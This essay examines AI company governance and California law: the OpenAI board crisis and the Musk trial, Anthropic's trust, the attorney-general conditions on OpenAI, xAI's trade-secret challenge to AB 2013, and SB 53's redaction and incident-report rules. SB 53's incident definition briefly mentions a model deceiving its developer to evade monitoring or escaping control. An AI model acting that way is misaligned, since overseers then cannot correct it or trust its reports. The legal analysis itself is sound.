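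Sutskever's lawyers had designated his testimony "highly confidential", yet anyone can now read much of it. That designation offers less protection once lawyers file a document with the court or show it to a jury, because court records are normally open and whoever wants them sealed has to justify it. Before the trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages, including partial depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and others, according to the newsletter Sources.

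Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers continued this openness at trial. "This is a public trial", she wrote in *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and she told the lawyers to publish every admitted exhibit by three o'clock the same afternoon. In another ruling she rejected most of two requests to seal documents and let Musk black out a single sentence. People outside a lawsuit can also ask for records. In the *Anoke v. Twitter Order* (2024), a federal court held that it could consider an outsider's request to unseal a corporate disclosure statement.

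Discovery mostly produces what someone knows to request. Sutskever had also written a memo about Brockman, which his lawyers held but had not handed over because, they said, Musk's side had never requested it. The argument was still going on weeks later, when Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Co-Founder Dodges Musk Contempt Bid, For Now*, reported that a magistrate judge had refused to let Musk start contempt proceedings against a co-founder, evidently Sutskever. The co-founder had limited what he would say in a second deposition and put conditions on a key document.

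### What the directors had seen

The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* contains much of what the board and the law firm left out. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it to the directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

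Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. The memo also said that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. He did not check it with Lightcap or speak to several others whom the memo named as witnesses. Asked why not, he said that it hadn't occurred to him and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

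One section of the memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought of the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. The model in question was GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever conceded that he knew of the matter only secondhand, and he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. The law firm's finding that the firing did not arise from safety concerns may still be correct, since the complaint was about honesty. But someone who read only the summary would not know that one of the alleged lies concerned a safety check.

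Toner's testimony at the trial supports the same conclusion. According to Fortune (2026), she said there had been no single cause but "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight by the board. None of this proves that Altman lied. Toner had voted to fire him, and Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI, though his lawyer would not let him say how large it was. Sutskever also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

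The jury never heard that a prominent law firm had investigated independently, although the public had received much the same assurance in 2024. Musk objected to that evidence, partly on the ground that OpenAI had disclosed privileged material selectively. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed witnesses to say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but not to rely on the scope or nature of the investigation, because testing it would have required a mini-trial.

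The trial lasted three weeks and ended on May 18, 2026. The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that this finding defeated both of his claims, breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and that the jurors never reached the question of Microsoft's role. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. She suggested that an appeal would be difficult because there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (The Decoder, 2026).

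The lawsuit made a lot of information public but did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission. It took a very rich plaintiff and more than two years. A settlement before the unsealing could have kept most of the papers private.

### The board beside a congressional committee

Voters elect the members of a congressional intelligence committee, and the agencies have no say in who joins it. OpenAI's directors chose their own colleagues, and Altman was one of the directors. Sutskever testified that he and Altman had discussed asking Toner to leave the board after she published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic, a rival developer. He said he had supported the idea at least at one point. Sutskever had also considered removing Altman for at least a year, but he waited until departures had left a majority of the board "not obviously friendly with Sam".

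Delaware law lets directors inspect a corporation's records, but if OpenAI's directors had asked for them, they might have alerted Altman, whom they were looking into. Intelligence agencies have a legal duty to keep the congressional intelligence committees informed without being asked. OpenAI's board depended on Altman for most of its information, so a lack of candor mattered a great deal to it.

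The directors seem to have had no investigators of their own. A congressional committee has professional staff who can spend months on one question, while the board had Sutskever, a research scientist who collected screenshots from another executive. The board also could not put anyone under oath, whereas a committee can issue subpoenas, and lying to it is a crime. The board could threaten to fire people who refused to talk, but that would have revealed the inquiry, and the directors apparently never questioned most of the people named in the memo.

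The board looked better protected from removal than the inspectors general whom President Trump dismissed in 2025. No shareholders could vote it out, and Altman could not fire it. But OpenAI's employees could leave, and most of the company's value would have gone with them. CIA staff who dislike a Senate inquiry cannot respond by moving the agency to another owner.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

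Anthropic has tried to give its overseers a firmer position. In September 2023, two months before the crisis at OpenAI, the company described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. Under the original plan, the number of directors it elects would grow in stages to a majority of the board within four years. The trust also receives notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company.

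Anthropic's board picked the first trustees. Trustees then elect their own successors to one-year terms. This removes management from the later choices, at least formally, but the public still selects none of the trustees. The trustees' main power also affects important decisions only indirectly. A trustee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release has to work through the directors, who may see the evidence differently.

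The trustees and the company can usually change the arrangement by agreement, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic justified this as a failsafe for an experiment and said that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but its announcement did not give the percentages. OpenAI's investors had no vote and had to apply pressure informally, whereas enough of Anthropic's investors acting together could rewrite the trust's powers. A formal threshold is probably better than threats made over a weekend, because everyone involved knows in advance what it takes to override the overseers, but outsiders can judge how strong the protection is only if they know the threshold.

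### Conditions from two elected attorneys general

The second attempt at a repair came from outside OpenAI, from the state attorneys general who police charitable assets like those it held. In December 2024 the company proposed to become an ordinary public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, alongside a separate nonprofit. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned over the restructuring, notes that this plan gave the nonprofit no explicit connection to AI safety. Rob Bonta of California said that his office had investigated for a year and a half. After OpenAI made concessions, he agreed in October 2025 not to oppose a revised plan in court (Fortune, 2025). Kathleen Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, also issued a statement of no objection.

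The main conditions concern who decides on safety and what they may take into account:

- On safety and security, the company's board may consider only the mission and not the financial interests of stockholders, under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025).
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and it can stop the release of a new product, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.
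- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the chair of that committee, may not sit on the company's board. The Delaware Attorney General's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that the company must give advance notice of significant changes in governance.

In a September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026) counted 20 concessions and called the mission-only duty the most important because it specifies what directors must ignore. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, can also appoint the company's directors, although it holds only about 26 percent of the company, a $130 billion stake, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

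If only two of the nonprofit's directors must stay off the company's board, the rest can sit on both and supervise themselves. The foundation's wealth also now rises and falls with OpenAI's value, whereas the independent directors of 2023 had no equity. One critic, Weissman, told the Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

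These conditions show that "no elected overseers" is too strong a description of OpenAI. A charity has no owners who could sue if its directors misused its assets, so the law gives that job largely to the attorney general, and voters in California and Delaware elect theirs. Both officials have staff lawyers and can demand documents, and OpenAI can't dismiss either of them. In these respects they resemble a congressional committee much more than a corporate board does. They have also said they would use the courts, and in November 2026 California did sue OpenAI, over an attack by its AI agents.

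Their supervision is narrower than that comparison suggests. An attorney general who dislikes a release decision has to persuade a judge that it broke the law or the agreement. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* notes that no Delaware public benefit corporation has ever been held liable for neglecting its public mission, and that the new structure shifts enforcement from public agencies toward shareholders. The officials also had unusual leverage in 2025, when OpenAI wanted their consent, and may not have it again. No charity controls Anthropic, so no attorney general has the same claim to supervise its mission. People outside California and Delaware cannot vote for either official.

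### Commercial pressure or a badly run dismissal

The crisis of 2023 seems at first to show that commercial incentives defeat private overseers. Three of the four directors held no equity, all four were bound to a charitable mission, and no investor could legally vote them out, but they still lost to people who owned shares or had invested in the company. The executives told the directors that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that its collapse would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. A charity's director can defend that position, but few employees could be expected to give up their jobs and savings for it.

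Defenders of private oversight can argue that these directors would have lost in any organization. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. The directors had the memo and its screenshots, but they acted on them without a full inquiry. Sutskever also said the directors were on a call with Anthropic's leaders that weekend about merging the two companies. That call would probably not have reassured employees who were already unsure whether to trust the board.

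Much of the missing evidence is now public, which allows a rough test of whether better communication alone would have saved the board. Altman remained chief executive after the trial, and Fortune reported that the verdict could clear the way for OpenAI to sell shares to the public. This is some evidence that better communication would not have been enough, but it is not conclusive, because by 2026 the complaints were years old and a different board had endorsed him.

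A better-prepared board would probably have faced a revolt too, since so many people stood to lose money. But if it had checked the memo's claims and shown the results in confidence to its interim chief executives and the staff, it might have kept the executives on its side, and perhaps some of the staff. The actual board also chose the most drastic measure available, whereas Congress can hold a hearing or trim a budget long before it tries to remove anyone. OpenAI's safety committee now has the smaller power to delay a product, which threatens far fewer people's savings than firing the chief executive. But if the committee used that power without explaining why, the staff would again have to choose between siding with it and siding with an executive they knew.

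## xAI v. Bonta and whether a state can force publication

California requires AI developers to publish information about the data they use to train their models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, is arguing in federal court that publication would destroy its trade secrets, and that the Constitution requires the state to pay for property it destroys.

### What AB 2013 makes developers publish

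California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other content) and offers it to Californians. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on its own website. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the twelve topics the summary must cover. Among other things, the developer must give:

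- the sources or owners of its datasets, and whether it bought or licensed them;
- the kinds of data they contain and roughly how many data points;
- whether they include copyrighted or personal information;
- whether it cleaned the data, and why;
- when it collected the data and first used it.

The law covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones. It exempts systems used only for security or for operating aircraft, and systems built for national security that only federal bodies can use. As Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, it has no exception for trade secrets. By contrast, California's later law on catastrophic risk, SB 53, lets companies redact them.

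The statute doesn't specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be, so a developer has to guess whether a page of generalities is enough or whether it must disclose details that would be valuable to a competitor. According to LawAI, which studies AI law, the statute also has no enforcement provision of its own, so the attorney general would probably have to use California's general law against unfair competition.

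OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries. OpenAI's summary lists broad groups of data, such as public material, data from partners, and information from users and human trainers, and dates the start of collection to about 2018. A rival would learn very little from it. xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on December 29, 2025, and posted its own limited summary the next day, PPC Land (2026) reported. It describes that summary as revealing no trade secrets, so the lawsuit is about what California might demand later.

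### What xAI fears losing

xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods for cleaning and refining them. The reasoning is simplest for sources. If a rival learned that xAI had trained on an archive it had overlooked, it could go and get the same archive.

xAI describes internal controls that resemble those for classified documents. Employees sign confidentiality terms, see only the datasets their work requires, and lose access when a project no longer needs it. The company also stages mock security breaches. These controls help to show that it takes reasonable measures to keep its information secret, which is half of the legal test for a trade secret. They say little about the other half, whether a competitor would profit from the information.

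In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) expects more such lawsuits from AI companies. Copyright probably does not cover a model's weights, because a mathematical process, not a human author, produces them. Patents are better suited to definable inventions than to the accumulated know-how behind most AI progress. Trade-secret law is therefore often a developer's only protection, and that protection ends when the secret becomes public.

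### The property argument, step by step

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A taking can include destroying property as well as seizing it.

xAI first has to show that a secret can be property at all. The Supreme Court settled most of that question in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Companies that wanted to register a pesticide had to give their data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which then used one company's data to judge a competitor's product. The justices held that trade secrets are private property under the Takings Clause. They also held that the EPA could not use data in this way without compensation if the company had submitted it while a statute promised secrecy. Companies that had submitted data without such a promise had no comparable claim, because they had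 no good reason to expect secrecy.

California never promised to keep xAI's training data secret. xAI relies instead on state and federal trade-secret statutes, which were in force when it began developing models in the spring of 2023. This is weaker support than Monsanto had, because the statutes let an owner sue someone who steals a secret but contain no guarantee against a legislature later requiring disclosure.

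Patents may have less constitutional protection than trade secrets. Musser cites a 2006 appeals court ruling that patent holders cannot bring a constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents. A company that publishes an invention in return for a patent may therefore be in a weaker position against the government than one that keeps its invention secret.

#### The total-loss rule

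A regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of a property counts as a taking, and the court does not weigh any other factors. Courts developed this rule for land, but it appeals to owners of trade secrets because publication permanently ends a secret. xAI makes a similar argument and adds that the state would be appropriating the company's right to exclude others, which the Court in *Monsanto* called central to the definition of a trade secret.

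The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, rejected the total-loss argument in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), about six months before Judge Jesus Bernal ruled on xAI's motion. The case concerned an Oregon law that requires drug makers to report pricing information to a state agency. The agency posts most of it online, but can publish what a company has marked as a trade secret only if disclosure is in the public interest. According to the property-law blog inversecondemnation, two of the court's reasons were that trade secrets are intangible and unlike land, and that the record did not clearly show that disclosure would make them totally useless.

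The second reason also applies to xAI, which could keep training Grok on the same data after publishing its sources and would lose only its lead over competitors. But a trade secret gets its legal value from that lead, so xAI can reasonably argue that losing it means losing the whole property. However, *Stolfi* binds the judges hearing xAI's appeal, and only a larger panel of the same court or the Supreme Court could overrule it.

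#### The three Penn Central factors

When the loss is less than total, courts apply a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978), a dispute over building an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. They weigh three factors:

1. how much economic value the owner loses;
2. how far the rule upsets reasonable investment-backed expectations, meaning what the owner could fairly count on when it put its money in;
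3. the character of the government's action, including whether it resembles an outright seizure and what public purpose it serves.

The first factor is hard to judge because outsiders do not know what xAI's secrets are. Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary would hurt the company much. OpenAI and Anthropic compete in the same market and evidently found the disadvantages of publishing bearable.

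On expectations, xAI stresses that it had been building models for months before legislators introduced AB 2013 in January 2024. Its claim of surprise is fair for Grok-1, which it released in November 2023, but much weaker for Grok-3 and Grok-4, which came out in 2025, after the governor had signed the law. The claim is therefore strongest for xAI's oldest models, whose secrets are probably worth the least by now.

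California, following *Stolfi*, replied that xAI should have expected closer regulation. The court in *Stolfi* reasoned that drug makers choose to work in a highly regulated industry and must expect new rules. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed when the drug makers asked the Supreme Court to hear their case, objects that *Monsanto* protected pesticide makers even though they too had worked under heavy regulation for decades. But the pesticide makers had an explicit promise, and neither xAI nor the drug makers can point to one.

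A better reply for xAI is that hardly any law regulated generative AI when the company started, so reasoning about highly regulated industries doesn't apply. Hattingh uses the same fact against xAI, arguing that no tradition protects summaries of training data and that a company entering such a new field could not reasonably assume it would stay unregulated. Both arguments make a company's rights depend partly on when the legislature acts. A disclosure rule announced early gives companies notice before they invest, so it is less likely to count as a taking than the same rule announced after they have spent billions.

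On the third factor, xAI argues that ordinary customers cannot use details about datasets, so the law in effect hands its property to its competitors. Hattingh answers that the public can use these details in several ways. Collection dates show where a model's knowledge may be out of date, and sources can point to likely biases. They can also help outsiders judge whether test questions got into the training data, which would inflate a model's test scores. That last use matters most for accountability, because developers cite test scores when they defend a release.

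Disclosure can also create risks. Musser warns that even high-level information about how a company collects data could help someone plant manipulated material for the company to collect. Hattingh lists the same threat as a reason for disclosure, since outsiders could then assess how exposed a model is. A list of particular websites would help both attackers and assessors, while a broad category such as "public internet data" gives them little to use.

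#### Philip Morris v. Reilly

xAI's most helpful precedent comes from the other side of the country. Massachusetts had ordered tobacco companies to disclose the ingredients of their products, and in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) the First Circuit struck the law down. Musser knows of no other case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

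The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One applied the total-loss rule because publishing a formula ends its protection. The other thought the rule covered only land, but found that the law failed the *Penn Central* test. The decision therefore has no single line of reasoning for other courts to adopt, and it does not bind courts in California.

The tobacco decision still helps xAI in one respect, because the companies won in 2002 even though their industry was heavily regulated, which is hard to reconcile with *Stolfi*. xAI also quotes a passage saying that a state should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before it completely destroys valuable trade secrets. But a competitor would need a tobacco formula to copy the product, and xAI has not shown that AB 2013 requires disclosure of anything comparable.

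### Why the judge refused to block the law

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case went on. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win. On March 4, 2026, Judge Bernal refused.

xAI won one point, according to PPC Land's account of the order. California had argued that the company lacked standing, meaning it had no real injury that would entitle it to sue. Bernal disagreed because xAI had published only a limited summary and the state would not rule out taking action against it.

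The property claim failed at the start because xAI described the industry in general and not its own practices. Bernal acknowledged that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but xAI never alleged that its datasets were unique, much larger or smaller than its rivals', or cleaned by distinctive methods. It also conceded in its complaint that many AI companies use overlapping data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

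The Air Force's claim in *Reynolds* was hardly more specific, yet the Supreme Court accepted it without reading the accident report. Bernal gave xAI no such deference, because a company that claims property has to identify what it owns. xAI could have asked to describe one dataset or cleaning method under seal, which would have let the judge read the description without revealing it to competitors. In xAI's defense, a company that doesn't know how much detail the state wants can't easily say which secret is in danger, but that is also a reason to wait until the state asks for something specific.

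xAI's claim that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak did somewhat better. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that it would succeed, though not a likelihood. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which a state can regulate more easily than other speech. The Ninth Circuit is willing to treat parts of such laws differently. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports a November 2026 ruling that let California require companies to report some greenhouse gas emissions but temporarily blocked other disclosures. xAI also argues that the law is unconstitutionally vague because a summary might have to be "100 words or 100 pages". Bernal found that claim undeveloped and noted that xAI used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" throughout its own complaint.

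### The appeal

xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. It later argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. California answered that xAI had still not identified a trade secret it would have to publish.

The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, sided with California on the speech claim. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarizes its July 22 brief, which argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. That argument does not settle the property claim, because a law can comply with the First Amendment and still require the state to compensate owners for property it destroys.

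The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. The court will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. The court had not published a decision by November 28. Bernal has paused the case in his court until the appeal is over, but developers must still publish their summaries.

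The Supreme Court could change the takings rule first. On June 22, 2026, it asked the federal government whether it should hear the challenge to Oregon's drug-pricing law (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). PhRMA (2026), the drug makers' trade group, asks in its petition whether companies in highly regulated industries automatically lack a reasonable expectation that their trade secrets will stay secret. Oregon replies in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that the mere possibility of future publication does not make the whole law a taking. California cannot fully rely on that argument, because AB 2013 requires developers to give the information directly to the public, without an official first deciding whether publication is justified.

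### A filtered dataset and the filter itself

Data cleaning shows the difference between a summary and a secret most clearly. Suppose a developer finds that its models get better at mathematics if it scores every web page by resemblance to a few thousand hand-picked pages and keeps only the best-scoring tenth.

Its summary might read, "We removed duplicate and low-quality pages to improve accuracy." That discloses whether it cleaned its data and why, as AB 2013 requires. The statement is very unlikely to contain a trade secret, because everyone in the field knows that developers do this. In its motion, xAI explains that developers must clean datasets before using them, and it objects to the cleaning requirement only to the extent that the state wants more than a yes or no. Without a trade secret there is no property to take, so the court would not reach the *Penn Central* factors.

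Now suppose California demanded the scoring formula, the hand-picked pages and the cutoff. If the developer had kept these secret, they would probably qualify as a trade secret, since a rival could copy in an afternoon what took months of experiments. Under the total-loss rule the developer would win at once, but *Stolfi* rules that out in California, so a court would have to weigh the factors:

- **Economic damage.** The loss would be large, and the state could not undo it by repealing the law.
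- **Expectations.** The developer's position would be strong if it built the filter before any state proposed such a rule, and much weaker if it built the filter afterwards.
- **Character and purpose.** A researcher might want the formula in order to check whether the filter throws out pages written in a particular dialect, which is a real public interest. But she could run that check under a duty of confidentiality, so California would have trouble explaining why competitors needed to see the formula too.

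A court could well find a taking here and require compensation. But it might not have to decide that question, because the developer could first argue that a scoring formula is not a "high-level summary", and judges usually prefer to settle a case on the words of a statute.

Data sources raise a harder question than filters, because AB 2013 expressly requires developers to disclose them. Describing a source as "public internet data" reveals nothing, but the name of an obscure archive might be very valuable to a competitor. If AB 2013 destroys a trade secret, it will probably be the identity of a source like that.

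### Opening a state secret costs the government nothing

The federal government can declassify its own document without compensating anyone because the information belongs to it. This reasoning doesn't cover a contractor's trade secret in the file. Declassification may still endanger an informant or spoil an intelligence operation, but those harms fall on the public and aren't losses of property that the government must compensate. A state that wants to publish a company's secret needs a statute, has to defend it in court, and may have to compensate the company.

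This result is strange because companies need a weaker reason for secrecy than governments do. To classify information, an official must expect its release to cause some damage to national security, while a company needs only a commercial advantage that it has tried to protect. A trade secret can still be harder to publish legally because it comes with a property right.

But money can settle a trade secret claim, whereas under *Reynolds* no amount of need can overcome a valid claim of state secrecy. The property right also protects more strongly against publication than against inspection. If an official or a court-appointed expert reads the scoring formula and keeps it confidential, the developer still has its secret and its lead. A state can therefore probably inspect the evidence to check whether a developer is telling the truth without compensating the developer. The Takings Clause is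 an obstacle mainly when the state wants to make that evidence public.

### Writing a disclosure law that survives

Musser offers legislators several ways to reduce the risk. One, taken directly from *Monsanto*, applies when a company must submit information to get a license or some other benefit. The law should not promise to keep the information secret, and it should say who may publish it and when, so that the company cannot later claim it relied on confidentiality.

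Some scholars object that such a law would impose an unconstitutional condition. The government can't always require people to give up a constitutional right in return for a permit, and a developer that must surrender its trade secrets before it can sell a model has little choice. *Monsanto* weakens this objection, because pesticide makers also needed government registration before they could sell. The objection is stronger against the part of AB 2013 that covers models released since 2022, because a company can decide to stay out of California next year but can't undo a past release there. Musser considers the law unsettled.

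Refusing to promise secrecy may also limit what a regulator learns, because a company that expects publication will write its reports with its competitors and critics in mind. The Air Force made a similar argument about airmen who talk to crash investigators.

Musser also suggests that legislators replace some disclosure requirements with performance rules, which would set a standard for what a model does without making the developer reveal how it was trained. This avoids the property problem, but only if people can agree on a standard, and Musser's own example shows how hard that is. In 2016 ProPublica reported that an algorithm for predicting repeat offenses was more likely to wrongly flag Black defendants than white ones. Computer scientists then proved that when groups have different underlying rates of reoffending or rearrest, no algorithm can satisfy several intuitive definitions of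 fairness at once. Legislators turned to disclosure partly because they could not agree on a numerical standard. Even if they had one, someone independent would have to test the model, so a performance rule still depends on outside access.

If a legislature wants trade secrets published, Musser thinks a compensation procedure may be the law's most important protection against being struck down. The Massachusetts tobacco law had no such procedure, and the First Circuit struck down the whole statute. The pesticide law sent disputes over compensation to arbitration first, under the EPA's supervision, and the Supreme Court accepted that arrangement. A state without a compensation procedure could still argue that it was acting in an emergency or protecting public health. Courts have given governments more leeway in those cases, but nobody knows whether judges would extend the exceptions to AI.

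Compensation could be expensive, since a single training method might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a rival. But an arbitrator cannot value a secret without learning what it is. xAI would have to produce the dataset or cleaning method that it never described to Judge Bernal, and a developer that could not show it had a valuable secret would not be compensated.

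## California's SB 53 and disclosure laws that let companies redact

SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk from AI, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. A company that keeps its secret loses no property, so the law mostly avoids the dispute in xAI's case. But it also lets the developer decide first what outsiders may read. A fact about a dangerous model may be published on the developer's website, disclosed only to the government, or kept inside the company.

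Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

### Who has to publish, and what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

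Outsiders may have trouble telling which companies are over the computing threshold, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much computing they used to train a model, and that amount could be a trade secret. A company that found a way to train an equally capable model with computing below the threshold would fall outside the law. The legislature seems to have foreseen both problems. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

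The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

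A large developer has to publish two documents about such risks:

- **A safety framework.** It describes how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside evaluators and how it guards unreleased model weights. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.
- **A transparency report** for each new or substantially modified frontier model, no later than its release. It summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and states how far outside evaluators were involved.

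Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses.

The law sets no minimum standard for either document. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that a company could write a framework that commits it to almost nothing, or drop a commitment by publishing a new version.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. The text does not limit this rule to the required documents, so it seems to cover interviews too. Large developers also may not misstate how well they follow their frameworks. Both rules exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

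A large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty clause does not mention smaller developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. It expects enforcement to depend on press reports, the attorney general's suspicions and tips from employees, whom SB 53 protects from retaliation.

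### Reports that only the state sees

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer would probably not have to report a spy who secretly copied a model.

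Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer also sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries may cover models the public does not know about.

The office must restrict reports on internal use to staff with "a specific need to know" the information. California took this rule from state secrecy but left out most of the checks that accompany it there. SB 53 does not give the office an overseer comparable to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee.

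Incident reports and internal-use summaries are also exempt from public-records requests. The California Legislature explained that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, which is a fair reason to keep them from the public at first. But legislators did not give themselves a right to read them either. The office and the attorney general may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. The provision does not mention the internal-use summaries.

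Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on incidents, with the details anonymized and combined. Few companies train models large enough for the law to cover, so the office will find it hard to describe an incident usefully without revealing which company was involved.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Such a contract could let the developer withhold information from California even if the information isn't classified.

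### The redaction clause

The statute's entire redaction rule is in section 22757.12(f), which applies when a developer "publishes documents to comply with this section". Martinez, in a post for the *American University Business Law Review*, infers that a developer cannot redact what it sends only to the state. This limit on redaction gives the state less information than it seems to, because the regular filings on internal use are summaries, and the developer can leave out whatever it would have redacted.

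SB 53 lets a developer make only those redactions that are "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. A company can therefore redact a passage to protect a competitive advantage, which is never a sufficient reason to classify a document. The law also lets a company's own staff decide that publishing a passage would harm national security, a judgment that the federal government reserves for authorized officials.

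The attorney general has some basis for challenging redactions, because the clause says "necessary" without adding "in the developer's opinion". The attorney general could sue a developer for redacting too much, on the theory that it had failed to publish a compliant document, and could request the original in discovery. But a court would have to accept that theory, and the attorney general would need some reason to suspect a passage that nobody outside the company had read.

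The developer must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction as far as the reason for redacting allows. A note such as "Test method removed: trade secret" is enough if a fuller one would reveal the method. Unlike the marking on a classified document, the note need not identify who made the decision or when the secrecy should end.

The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years. The clause does not specify who may ask to read it during that time, or when the public may read it. After five years the developer may delete it, so the public may never see it.

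SB 53 has no procedure for contesting a redaction. The developer needs nobody's approval to redact, and the statute does not explicitly give the state a right to see the original. There is also no appeals panel like the one for classified documents. A researcher who thinks a developer has hidden too much can write to the attorney general, who is not required to act.

### A test procedure under a black bar

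Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. The developer invents a test that is much cheaper than anyone else's and easy for a competitor to copy from a one-sentence description. The model scores below the developer's danger threshold. In its transparency report, the developer gives the score but redacts the description of the test, noting that the method is a trade secret.

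SB 53 probably allows a company to publish a test score while withholding the test procedure from everyone outside it. The public then can't tell whether the test was hard enough for a low score to mean anything. The state can't either, because no filing requires the company to disclose the procedure.

A developer may not even need to redact. The law requires only a summary of each assessment, so the report could mention "an internal evaluation of biological risk" and give no further details. Unlike a redaction, an omission doesn't show readers that something is missing, and the developer doesn't have to justify it or keep the original for five years.

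*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) uses a similar example of a test that a rival could reconstruct from its basic premise. The article appeared two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, when New York, Illinois and Michigan had comparable bills. It proposed two changes.

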